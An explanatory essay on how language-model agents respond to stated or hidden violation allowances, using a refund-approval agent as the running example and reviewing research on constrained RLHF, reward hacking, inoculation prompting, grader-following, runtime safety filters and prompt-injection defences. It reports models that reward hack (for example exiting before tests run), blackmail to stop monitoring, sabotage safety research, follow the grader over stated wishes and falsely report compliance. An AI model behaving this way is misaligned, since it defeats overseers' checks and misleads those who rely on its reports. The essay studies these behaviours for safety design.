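Suppose a separate model scores the harm in each answer and counts any score above zero as unsafe. A language model answers ten prompts. Nine answers score −2 and one scores 15, so the average is −0.3, which meets a limit of zero. If the model were needlessly cautious on the nine harmless questions and those answers scored −3, the tenth could score 27 and the average would be zero, which still meets the limit.

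Peng and colleagues prevent this "safety compensation" with an excess-cost limit, which counts every negative score as zero before averaging. The original ten answers then average 1.5, and only making the tenth answer safer can lower that average. During training, their method improves safe answers for helpfulness alone and unsafe answers for both helpfulness and safety. The weight on safety grows as long as any unsafe answers remain, up to a ceiling, and unlike an ordinary λ, it never falls.

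They tested this on two small models against two methods that limit only the average, SafeRLHF and SACPO:

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44% | 24% | – |
| | SafeRLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% | −0.71 |
| | SACPO | −8.32 | 81% | 60% | −0.19 |
| | Per-prompt penalty | −13.85 | 96% | 72% | +1.01 |
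| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 42% | 22% | – |
| | SafeRLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% | −1.20 |
| | SACPO | 4.12 | 54% | 25% | +2.90 |
| | Per-prompt penalty | −12.43 | 91% | 69% | +0.16 |

SafeRLHF brought Llama's average score from the cost model well below zero, but the same cost model still rated 23% of its answers unsafe. The per-prompt penalty left 9% unsafe and did not reduce helpfulness. The cost model probably overstates the safety of methods trained against it, and GPT-4's ratings, on a partly different set of prompts, were much harsher. But the cost model and GPT-4 both rated the per-prompt penalty safest for both language models.

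*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also replaces negative values with zero, but it averages first, so its penalty on the ten answers above would be zero, because their average is −0.3. The paper's reason for averaging first is that enforcing a limit on every answer makes training brittle. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that this can be avoided by penalizing the average excess instead of the single worst answer.

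These models were never given a limit or a balance, so the results don't directly address disclosure, but they matter for an agent that trains with many different allowances. Lamb and colleagues warn that if all budgets share one constraint, a model can exceed the tight ones and offset this by staying well under the generous ones. A refund agent that trained on weeks with allowances of 0 and 10 could learn to ignore the number in its instructions, give five unapproved refunds every week, and still comply on average. To prevent this, they set a separate constraint for each budget.

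### Permission changes what a violation teaches

Training can also affect how a model behaves outside the task. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by writing a program that exits before any tests can run. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to do this on coding tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere, for instance by sabotaging safety research. According to the summary of that work in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the most reliable remedy was *inoculation prompting*, which means using a prompt during training that describes reward hacking as acceptable.

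Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and described two possible hacks in the prompt. Some runs also included permission, such as "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity", and explained that this would help developers find weaknesses. Afterwards, they put the models in unrelated situations. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, and in another it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

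In five runs without permission, the models that learned to hack had misconduct scores between 0.25 and 0.36. With permission, models still learned to hack, but their scores were very similar to those of models that never learned to hack. Permission therefore stopped the hacking from spreading to other misconduct, presumably because the model was no longer learning to do something it took to be wrong.

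In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found a related effect in models trained to imitate examples. They trained copies of a model on code that passed one visible test and failed the others. For some copies, they added an instruction to write that kind of code. When they removed the instruction after training, those copies cheated less and solved more problems than copies trained without it. Unrelated instructions, such as one against writing C#, worked much worse.

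The method is sensitive to wording. In a test on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". The method may also fail altogether. Jose and Stastny cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute that found no measurable benefit. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide such misconduct, so that it appears only when the prompt contains particular triggers.

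Permission also seems to work only in some forms. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as useful and acceptable. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But it picked up hacking faster, and its misconduct scores afterwards were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than without any permission. They suspect the documents strengthened the link between hacking and misconduct instead of breaking it as intended. A shop that taught its agent a tolerance through general policy documents could therefore get a different result from one that stated it in each training prompt.

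### What "three allowed" might teach

The inoculation prompts permit every violation. Nobody seems to have tested a partial permission such as "three allowed", so what follows is inference.

The first three violations would probably be less likely to spread to other settings than the same violations under a flat ban. But this limited permission might protect less well than full permission. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each prompt brought out the bad behavior before training and how well it later protected against that behavior. In the four cases where they could compare the two, the correlations were between 0.57 and 0.90. An instruction that permits three violations but discourages them may bring them out only weakly, and so give only weak protection.

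A fourth violation could do more damage because the instructions now clearly forbid it. If faulty scoring rewards it anyway, the agent learns that breaking an explicit rule earns reward. This resembles the situation in which misconduct spread.

Inoculation works by linking the violation to the permission, which developers then remove before anyone uses the model. The most important difference is that a violation allowance stays in the instructions after training. An agent that has learned to break the approval rule only when a prompt permits it would still see "3 left" every week, and might break the rule as a result. Inoculation could limit the harm to other behavior while making the agent more likely to spend its allowance.

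### Following the score over the stated rule

If the rule in the instructions differs from the one that training enforces, a model may learn the enforced one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that this tendency can grow during training. The evidence comes from saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training.

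They trained each copy further on invented documents about two parties, the automated grader that scores the model's work and OpenAI's leadership. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while the leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, they swapped the two preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed that tool to finish. This is how often it broke the promise:

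| Stage of training | Grader wants the task finished | Grader wants honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late copy followed the grader in both cases, against the leadership's wishes. The gap also widened between the early and late copies in a second test, where completing the task meant falsifying a report. The researchers ran a similar comparison on harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The grader's influence grew there too on average, though the evidence was mixed on two of the four main task sets. In a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, training to reward hack raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points.

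Suppose the shop instructs its agent to get approval for every refund over $50, but training deducts points only starting with the sixth unapproved refund. An agent that tracks the score would learn that the first five carry no penalty, even if nobody mentioned an allowance. Czech drivers failed to discover a secret speed tolerance in four years, but each of them got few tickets to learn from, whereas a model gets a score after every training episode. Leaving the allowance out of the prompt is therefore little protection if training has already revealed it.

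Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs about the grader without changing what it rewarded, and they did not test numerical limits. An agent might also respond to a stated allowance because it treats the number as a clue to how it will be scored. In that case, "3 left" would affect even a model that gave no weight to the shop's wishes.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to show a language model, trained or untrained, its remaining violation allowance and measure whether it breaks more rules. In one of the closest studies, Lamb and colleagues show models a balance and train them on it, but the balance counts tokens, calls and steps rather than violations. Another, *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, has a budget for harm, but a separate check enforces it, so the study tests whether the check can contain an agent, not whether knowing the balance changes what the agent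 tries to do.

Lamb and colleagues' design would need few changes. A researcher could limit unapproved refunds instead of tokens, draw a new allowance for each practice week and deduct the same number of points whenever the model exceeded it. The researcher would show one copy of the model its remaining allowance and show another copy an unrelated line. If the first copy gave more unapproved refunds than the second without exceeding the limit more often, it would have learned to spend its allowance.

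The researcher should then test both copies with no allowance in the prompt, and on other rules, to see whether the trained behavior carries over to these cases.

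## Choosing what to tell a language model agent about its limits

The shop has to decide what to tell its refund agent about the limit of five unapproved refunds a week. Nobody seems to have compared the options for a violation allowance, so the table below is based on the mechanisms described earlier and the most closely related evidence.

| What the shop does | Likely effect on the agent | Nearest evidence | Main cost |
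|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing and enforces the limit | Has no number to aim for | Coding agents gained nothing from knowing their token cap | Accidental overshoot, and distrust if the agent finds out |
| States the rule but no tolerance | Keeps its reluctance to break the rule | Czech drivers never found the secret speed tolerance | Hedging: the agent may ask for approval too often |
| States the total | May read it as permission | Parents in Haifa came later once lateness had a small price | The agent can lose count |
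| Shows a running balance | Needs less safety margin and sees unused room | Search agents and the pendulum controller used more | Higher use, often on violations of little value |
| Warns only when little is left | Becomes careful near the limit | Drivers close to losing their licence | No warning yet means there is room left |
| Limits each action | Can't save up for one severe violation | Simulated cars, described below | Blocks some valuable actions |
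| Charges for every violation and caps the total | Gains less from each violation | Theory, and drivers who pay fines as well as collecting points | A small charge may look like a price |

The shop doesn't need to tell the agent about a token cap, because software can enforce the cap by cutting the agent off. The shop has to state the approval rule, though, since an agent that has never heard of the rule will routinely break it. What remains to be decided is how much to tell the agent about the tolerance.

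### The rule without the tolerance

The best evidence on this choice comes from *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026). In the study, twelve language models each acted as a company's purchasing assistant and had to pick a supplier of toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier with an environmental certificate charged $5,200, while the cheapest without one charged $2,800 and was also faster and better.

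In one version, the instructions said only that a state regulation required certified suppliers. In another, they added that audits were unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. The fine equals the saving, so an unlikely fine makes breaking the rule the cheaper choice on average. Here is how often five of the models obeyed:

| Model | Rule only | Rule and a small, unlikely fine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% |
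| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% |

Ten of the twelve models always obeyed the bare rule. When text about a fine was added, five of the twelve still always obeyed and the other seven obeyed less often. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to the Haifa day-care centres, where a fine also made a rule look like a cost. The added text also said that audits were unlikely, so the test can't show whether the fine or the low chance of an audit mattered. An allowance would be more lenient still, because the refund agent would know that its first five violations carried no penalty.

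In a third version, the models were told that certified suppliers were "not mandatory" but that audits were likely and the fine was $7,200. Four models still chose a certified supplier every time. Gemini 3 Flash did so only 18% of the time, although the expected fine was far larger than the saving. So for some models, explicit permission seems to outweigh a strong financial reason to comply.

A rule stated on its own still needs enforcement. In *LiveMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) had five models trade on live markets with pretend money for about 30 days. In one set-up, the models were given hard trading rules that took priority over softer preferences. GPT-5.4's pass rate on the hard rules was only 68%.

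Leaving out the tolerance is also different from denying it. If the shop wrote "any unapproved refund triggers a review" and then ignored the first five, it would be lying to its agent. An agent that found out might trust the shop's other instructions less, though no experiment described here tests this.

### Who keeps the count

An agent that knows only the total has to count its own violations, and it can't count a mistake it didn't notice. It may also misreport the ones it did notice. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined the final reports that agents wrote after breaking a rule. Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance in 12 of 20 cases and Muse Glimmer 30B in 12 of 19, while two other models did so in none of their combined 15 cases. If the shop shows its agent a balance, the number should come from the payment records.

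The form of the message matters too, at least for resource budgets. *Mind the Cap* (2026) kept the enforced limit on an answer at 2,048 tokens, which rarely mattered, and changed only the limit stated in the prompt. A tighter stated limit detectably raised accuracy in one of the four main tests, and the other three showed no detectable effect. A machine-readable tag giving the same number had no detectable effect in any of twelve tests. An agent might therefore ignore "violations_remaining: 3" in a block of data but respond to "you have 3 left" in a sentence.

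A running balance is most useful where hedging does the most harm. Google's engineers, for example, would delay new features without one. When the refund agent hedges, the shop loses only a manager's time, and the manager can watch the balance without showing it to the agent.

### How agents respond to a warning

One compromise could be to warn the agent only when it nears the limit. After its fourth unapproved refund of the week, it would learn that the shop would accept only one more. This should give it some of the caution of a driver with 14 penalty points, without revealing the allowance on Monday. But the warning comes too late if the agent issues several refunds in one batch, and an agent that expects the warning can infer from its absence that it has plenty of its allowance left.

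In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) tested what agents do after a warning, though each warning concerned a single violation and didn't state how many more were allowed. Seven models carried out arithmetic procedures with strict rules about which tools to call, in what order and how often. When a call broke a rule, the software blocked it and explained why. If the agent's next call was identical, the software treated it as a deliberate override and let it through.

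Agents could therefore break any of these rules by asking twice, but they rarely did:

| Type of rule | Warnings | Share where the agent repeated the call |
|---|---|---|
| Which branch to follow | 1,213 | 0.16% |
| How many times to call a tool | 10,088 | 0.50% |
| Order of calls | 62,811 | 1.08% |
| Details taken from the instructions | 61,111 | 4.08% |

These percentages are encouraging, but they leave out agents that broke the rule again in a slightly different way and got another warning. Gemma-4-26B-A4B alone accounted for about 96,000 warnings in 360 runs, so it can't have learned much from them. The violations were also mostly mistakes that gained the agent nothing. A refund agent that skips approval to settle a complaint has more reason to keep breaking the rule after a warning.

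Elkoussy and Perez also tried a stricter setting that works like a small violation allowance. The software blocked each violation and ended the run after three violations of the same rule. On average, agents got 52% of the answers right, compared with 67% when they only received warnings and 65% with no enforcement. Once a run ended, the agent could no longer recover from early mistakes. An allowance that stops all work when it runs out can be worse than one that sends the remaining cases to a manager.

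### Filters that keep the balance outside the agent

The shop could also let software use the balance and keep it out of the prompt. Two recent designs do this.

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* turns the remaining allowance into a limit on each action, which it calls constraint projection:

threshold = (remaining allowance ÷ steps left) × g

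Here g is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks in dense or fast-changing traffic. The filter allows an action if its predicted cost is at or below the threshold, and otherwise replaces it with a safer one. After each step, the filter subtracts the actual cost from the allowance.

The filter reduced the average collision rate of simulated cars from 0.0822 to 0.0069 across four driving tasks, each with four levels of changing traffic. It also let the cars get closer to hazards, reducing the smallest distance in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and traffic level. The paper describes this as a benefit because the cars avoided collisions without keeping needlessly large gaps. The driving policy was the same with and without the filter, so it had not learned to rely on the filter's protection. A policy trained with the filter might take more risks.

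The formula also has the awkward property that saved allowance makes the filter more permissive, while an action that passes the check can never make it stricter. Suppose the allowance is 10, five steps remain and g is 1. The threshold is 10 ÷ 5 = 2. If the first action uses 2, the next threshold is 8 ÷ 4, which is again 2. If the first action uses none, the next threshold rises to 2.5, and after more such actions it reaches 3.3, 5 and finally 10. Apart from changes in traffic, the threshold tightens only if an action uses more than the threshold allowed, although the paper describes it as tightening when the budget shrinks.

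This would be a bad way to limit unapproved refunds. Say that each week the agent handles 100 refunds over $50, and each unapproved one counts as 1 against the allowance. The threshold starts at 0.05, so the filter blocks every violation. By the time five refunds remain, the threshold has risen to 1, and the filter would let all five through without approval. The filter alone would cause the September spending rush, even if the agent knew nothing about its allowance.

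Limits on single actions work better when violations vary in size. The shop already has one, since the agent can refund up to $50 without asking.

The filter in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* instead compares each step's estimated risk with the whole remaining budget. To estimate the risk, the system generates several possible outputs for the action, scores the harm in each and takes a weighted average of the worst scores. If a step is too risky and the retries (three, for example) also fail, the system gives a fixed safe response and ends the task. A step that exactly uses up the budget also ends the task.

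The tests used attackers who tried to make agents take harmful actions. These are the average success rates of the attacks across four models:

| Defence | Malicious text in the user's request | Malicious text in material the agent reads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 49% |
| Full system | 45% | 30% |
| System without the shared budget | 86% | 55% |

The shared budget was the most important part of the system, and agents did no worse on ordinary tasks. Larger budgets let through more steps, both useful and harmful.

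This filter would let through the refund agent's first five violations and then stop its work. It checks only whether a step fits the budget, not whether the step is worth its risk. An agent that learned this from the refusals would have the same incentive to use up its allowance as under any other cap. Two things reduce the temptation in practice. While the budget lasted, the agents had the same prompt as under the other defences, so they weren't urged to use what was left. And because the check assumes a bad case, a step usually uses less of the budget than estimated, which leaves a safety margin.

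Either filter could be combined with a penalty for every violation, so that an action can use the allowance only if its benefit outweighs the penalty.

### Leaving the limit vague

The shop might write only that "too many" unapproved refunds will trigger a review. Legal scholars have studied this kind of uncertainty for decades and don't find that it always makes people careful. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) sets out a formal model of it, and *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1984) discusses legal applications.

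Suppose the agent chooses a number of violations, x, without knowing the limit. Its violations do L(x) of harm, and F(x) is the chance that the limit turns out to be below x. If the agent is over the limit, it pays for all the harm. Let x\* be the level at which one more violation would gain the agent exactly as much as it would harm the shop. At that level, the agent's expected gain from slightly more violations is

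[1 − F(x\*)] × L′(x\*) − F′(x\*) × L(x\*)

where L′ is the extra harm from one more violation and F′ is the extra chance of being over the limit. The first term encourages violations, since the agent might get away with them. The second discourages them, since stopping earlier gives the agent a better chance of paying nothing. If the second term is larger, the agent is too cautious. If the first is larger, it isn't cautious enough.

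For example, say every violation does equal harm, x\* is 5, and the agent's guesses about the limit form a bell curve around 5. Vagueness about the limit then makes the agent too cautious if the standard deviation is below about 4, and not cautious enough if it is higher. This threshold is rough because the bell curve includes negative limits, which are impossible.

*Behavior Under Vague Standards* (Hoeppner and Lyhs, 2016) reports the same pattern in a laboratory experiment. People were more careful than they needed to be when the limit varied slightly, but less careful than they should have been when it varied more. Even the smallest variation made individual choices erratic.

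If the agent is penalized only for harm beyond the limit, as under an excess-cost limit, the second term disappears. Calfee and Craswell show that uncertainty can then only make the agent less careful than it should be, because going slightly over brings almost no penalty. A vague limit needs a noticeable penalty for the first violation past it. Calfee and Craswell also find that uncertainty makes people who dislike risk more cautious.

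It is hard to say which case a language model would fall into, because its estimate of "too many" would come from its training data, and the shop can't easily tell how uncertain that estimate is. If the model trained under the real limit, it may have already learned that limit, in which case the vague wording would change little.

### Four ways to write the refund instruction

The following numbers are predictions from the mechanisms, not experimental results. The example uses the five shortcuts from earlier, worth 10, 6, 3, 1 and 0 points to the agent, and again assumes that its reluctance to break a rule subtracts 4 points per violation. Early in the week, the agent also gives two unapproved refunds without noticing, because it misreads the amounts. More than five unapproved refunds trigger a review.

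| Instruction | Deliberate | Accidental | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Refunds over $50 need a manager's approval." | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B. The same, plus "You may give up to five a week without it." | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| C. The same as B, plus a balance from the payment records, now "3 left" | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| D. The same as A, plus "Each one without approval costs you 4 points, and more than five trigger a review." | 1 or 2 | 2 | 3 or 4 |

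Under A, the agent takes only the two best shortcuts, as before. A real agent may do better, since most of the models that Okamoto and colleagues tested always obeyed a bare rule.

B removes the reluctance, so the agent takes four. By its own count it is within the limit, but the two accidents put it over.

The balance in C includes the accidents, so the agent gives up its least valuable shortcut and avoids the review. It still commits more violations than under A. If it also knows that the allowance expires on Sunday, it will probably save some violations and later use them for worse reasons.

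The result under D depends on whether the charge adds to the agent's reluctance or replaces it. If the charge adds to the reluctance, each violation counts as a loss of 8 points to the agent, and only the best shortcut is worth taking. If the charge replaces the reluctance, the agent takes two shortcuts, as under A. A charge of half a point could be worse than no charge, because if it replaced the reluctance, the agent would take four shortcuts and end the week over the limit.

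D also assumes that points described in a prompt will affect the agent's behavior. Ramp Labs' coding agents didn't visibly respond when they were told that spending would lower their score. The charge is more likely to work if the shop also applies it in training.

If these predictions are right, the shop should use A if it wants few violations in total, and C only if avoiding a bad week matters much more. D might beat both, but it is the riskiest to get wrong. Okamoto and colleagues found large differences between models, so the shop should test all four options on its own agent with simulated customers, and record when violations happen as well as how many.

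### Mistakes and deliberate violations

Most of the difficulty comes from using one allowance for two kinds of event. The shop tolerates five unapproved refunds because it expects honest mistakes, such as reading $80 as $30, which nobody can eliminate with reasonable effort. It has no reason to tolerate an agent that knows it needs approval and skips it, because the agent can avoid every deliberate violation by choosing not to commit it.

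Some acts should have no allowance, even for mistakes, because they can't be undone. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) studies a guard program that handles a queue of requests, such as deleting files or approving refunds. Some items are off limits, such as a file the owner must keep for a court case. The paper treats these actions as irreversible, so it counts a single wrong approval as a violation. It also finds that a history of correct approvals can lead the guard to approve something it shouldn't, which suggests that the refund agent may make more mistakes after a long run of routine refunds.

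The same paper shows how an average error rate can mislead anyone estimating how many mistakes to expect. Suppose half of the restricted items never get past the guard and the other half always do, so the average approval rate is 50% per request. If every item instead had an independent 50% chance on each request, 97% would get through within five requests, but here only 50% do. A shop that sets its allowance from an average error rate can therefore set it far too high. Counting the mistakes in whole trial weeks is safer.

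To budget only for mistakes, the shop has to tell them apart from deliberate violations. The agent's stated reasoning often helps. Okamoto and colleagues examined more than 6,000 violations and found that the models mentioned the rule 96% of the time, so they were usually breaking it knowingly. The rate of violations without a mention of the rule ranged from 1.6% to 7.4% across models. But an agent that learned that only deliberate violations were penalized would have a reason to stop mentioning the rule.

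The shop could therefore keep the tolerance of five in the manager's procedures, apply it only to mistakes, and review every deliberate violation. It would instruct the agent never to knowingly skip approval and to report any mistake it notices. These instructions are truthful and give the agent no allowance to use up. Where possible, the payment system should also refuse large refunds that lack an approval code before any money moves. Elkoussy and Perez caution that blocking an agent halfway through a transaction can itself cause harm.
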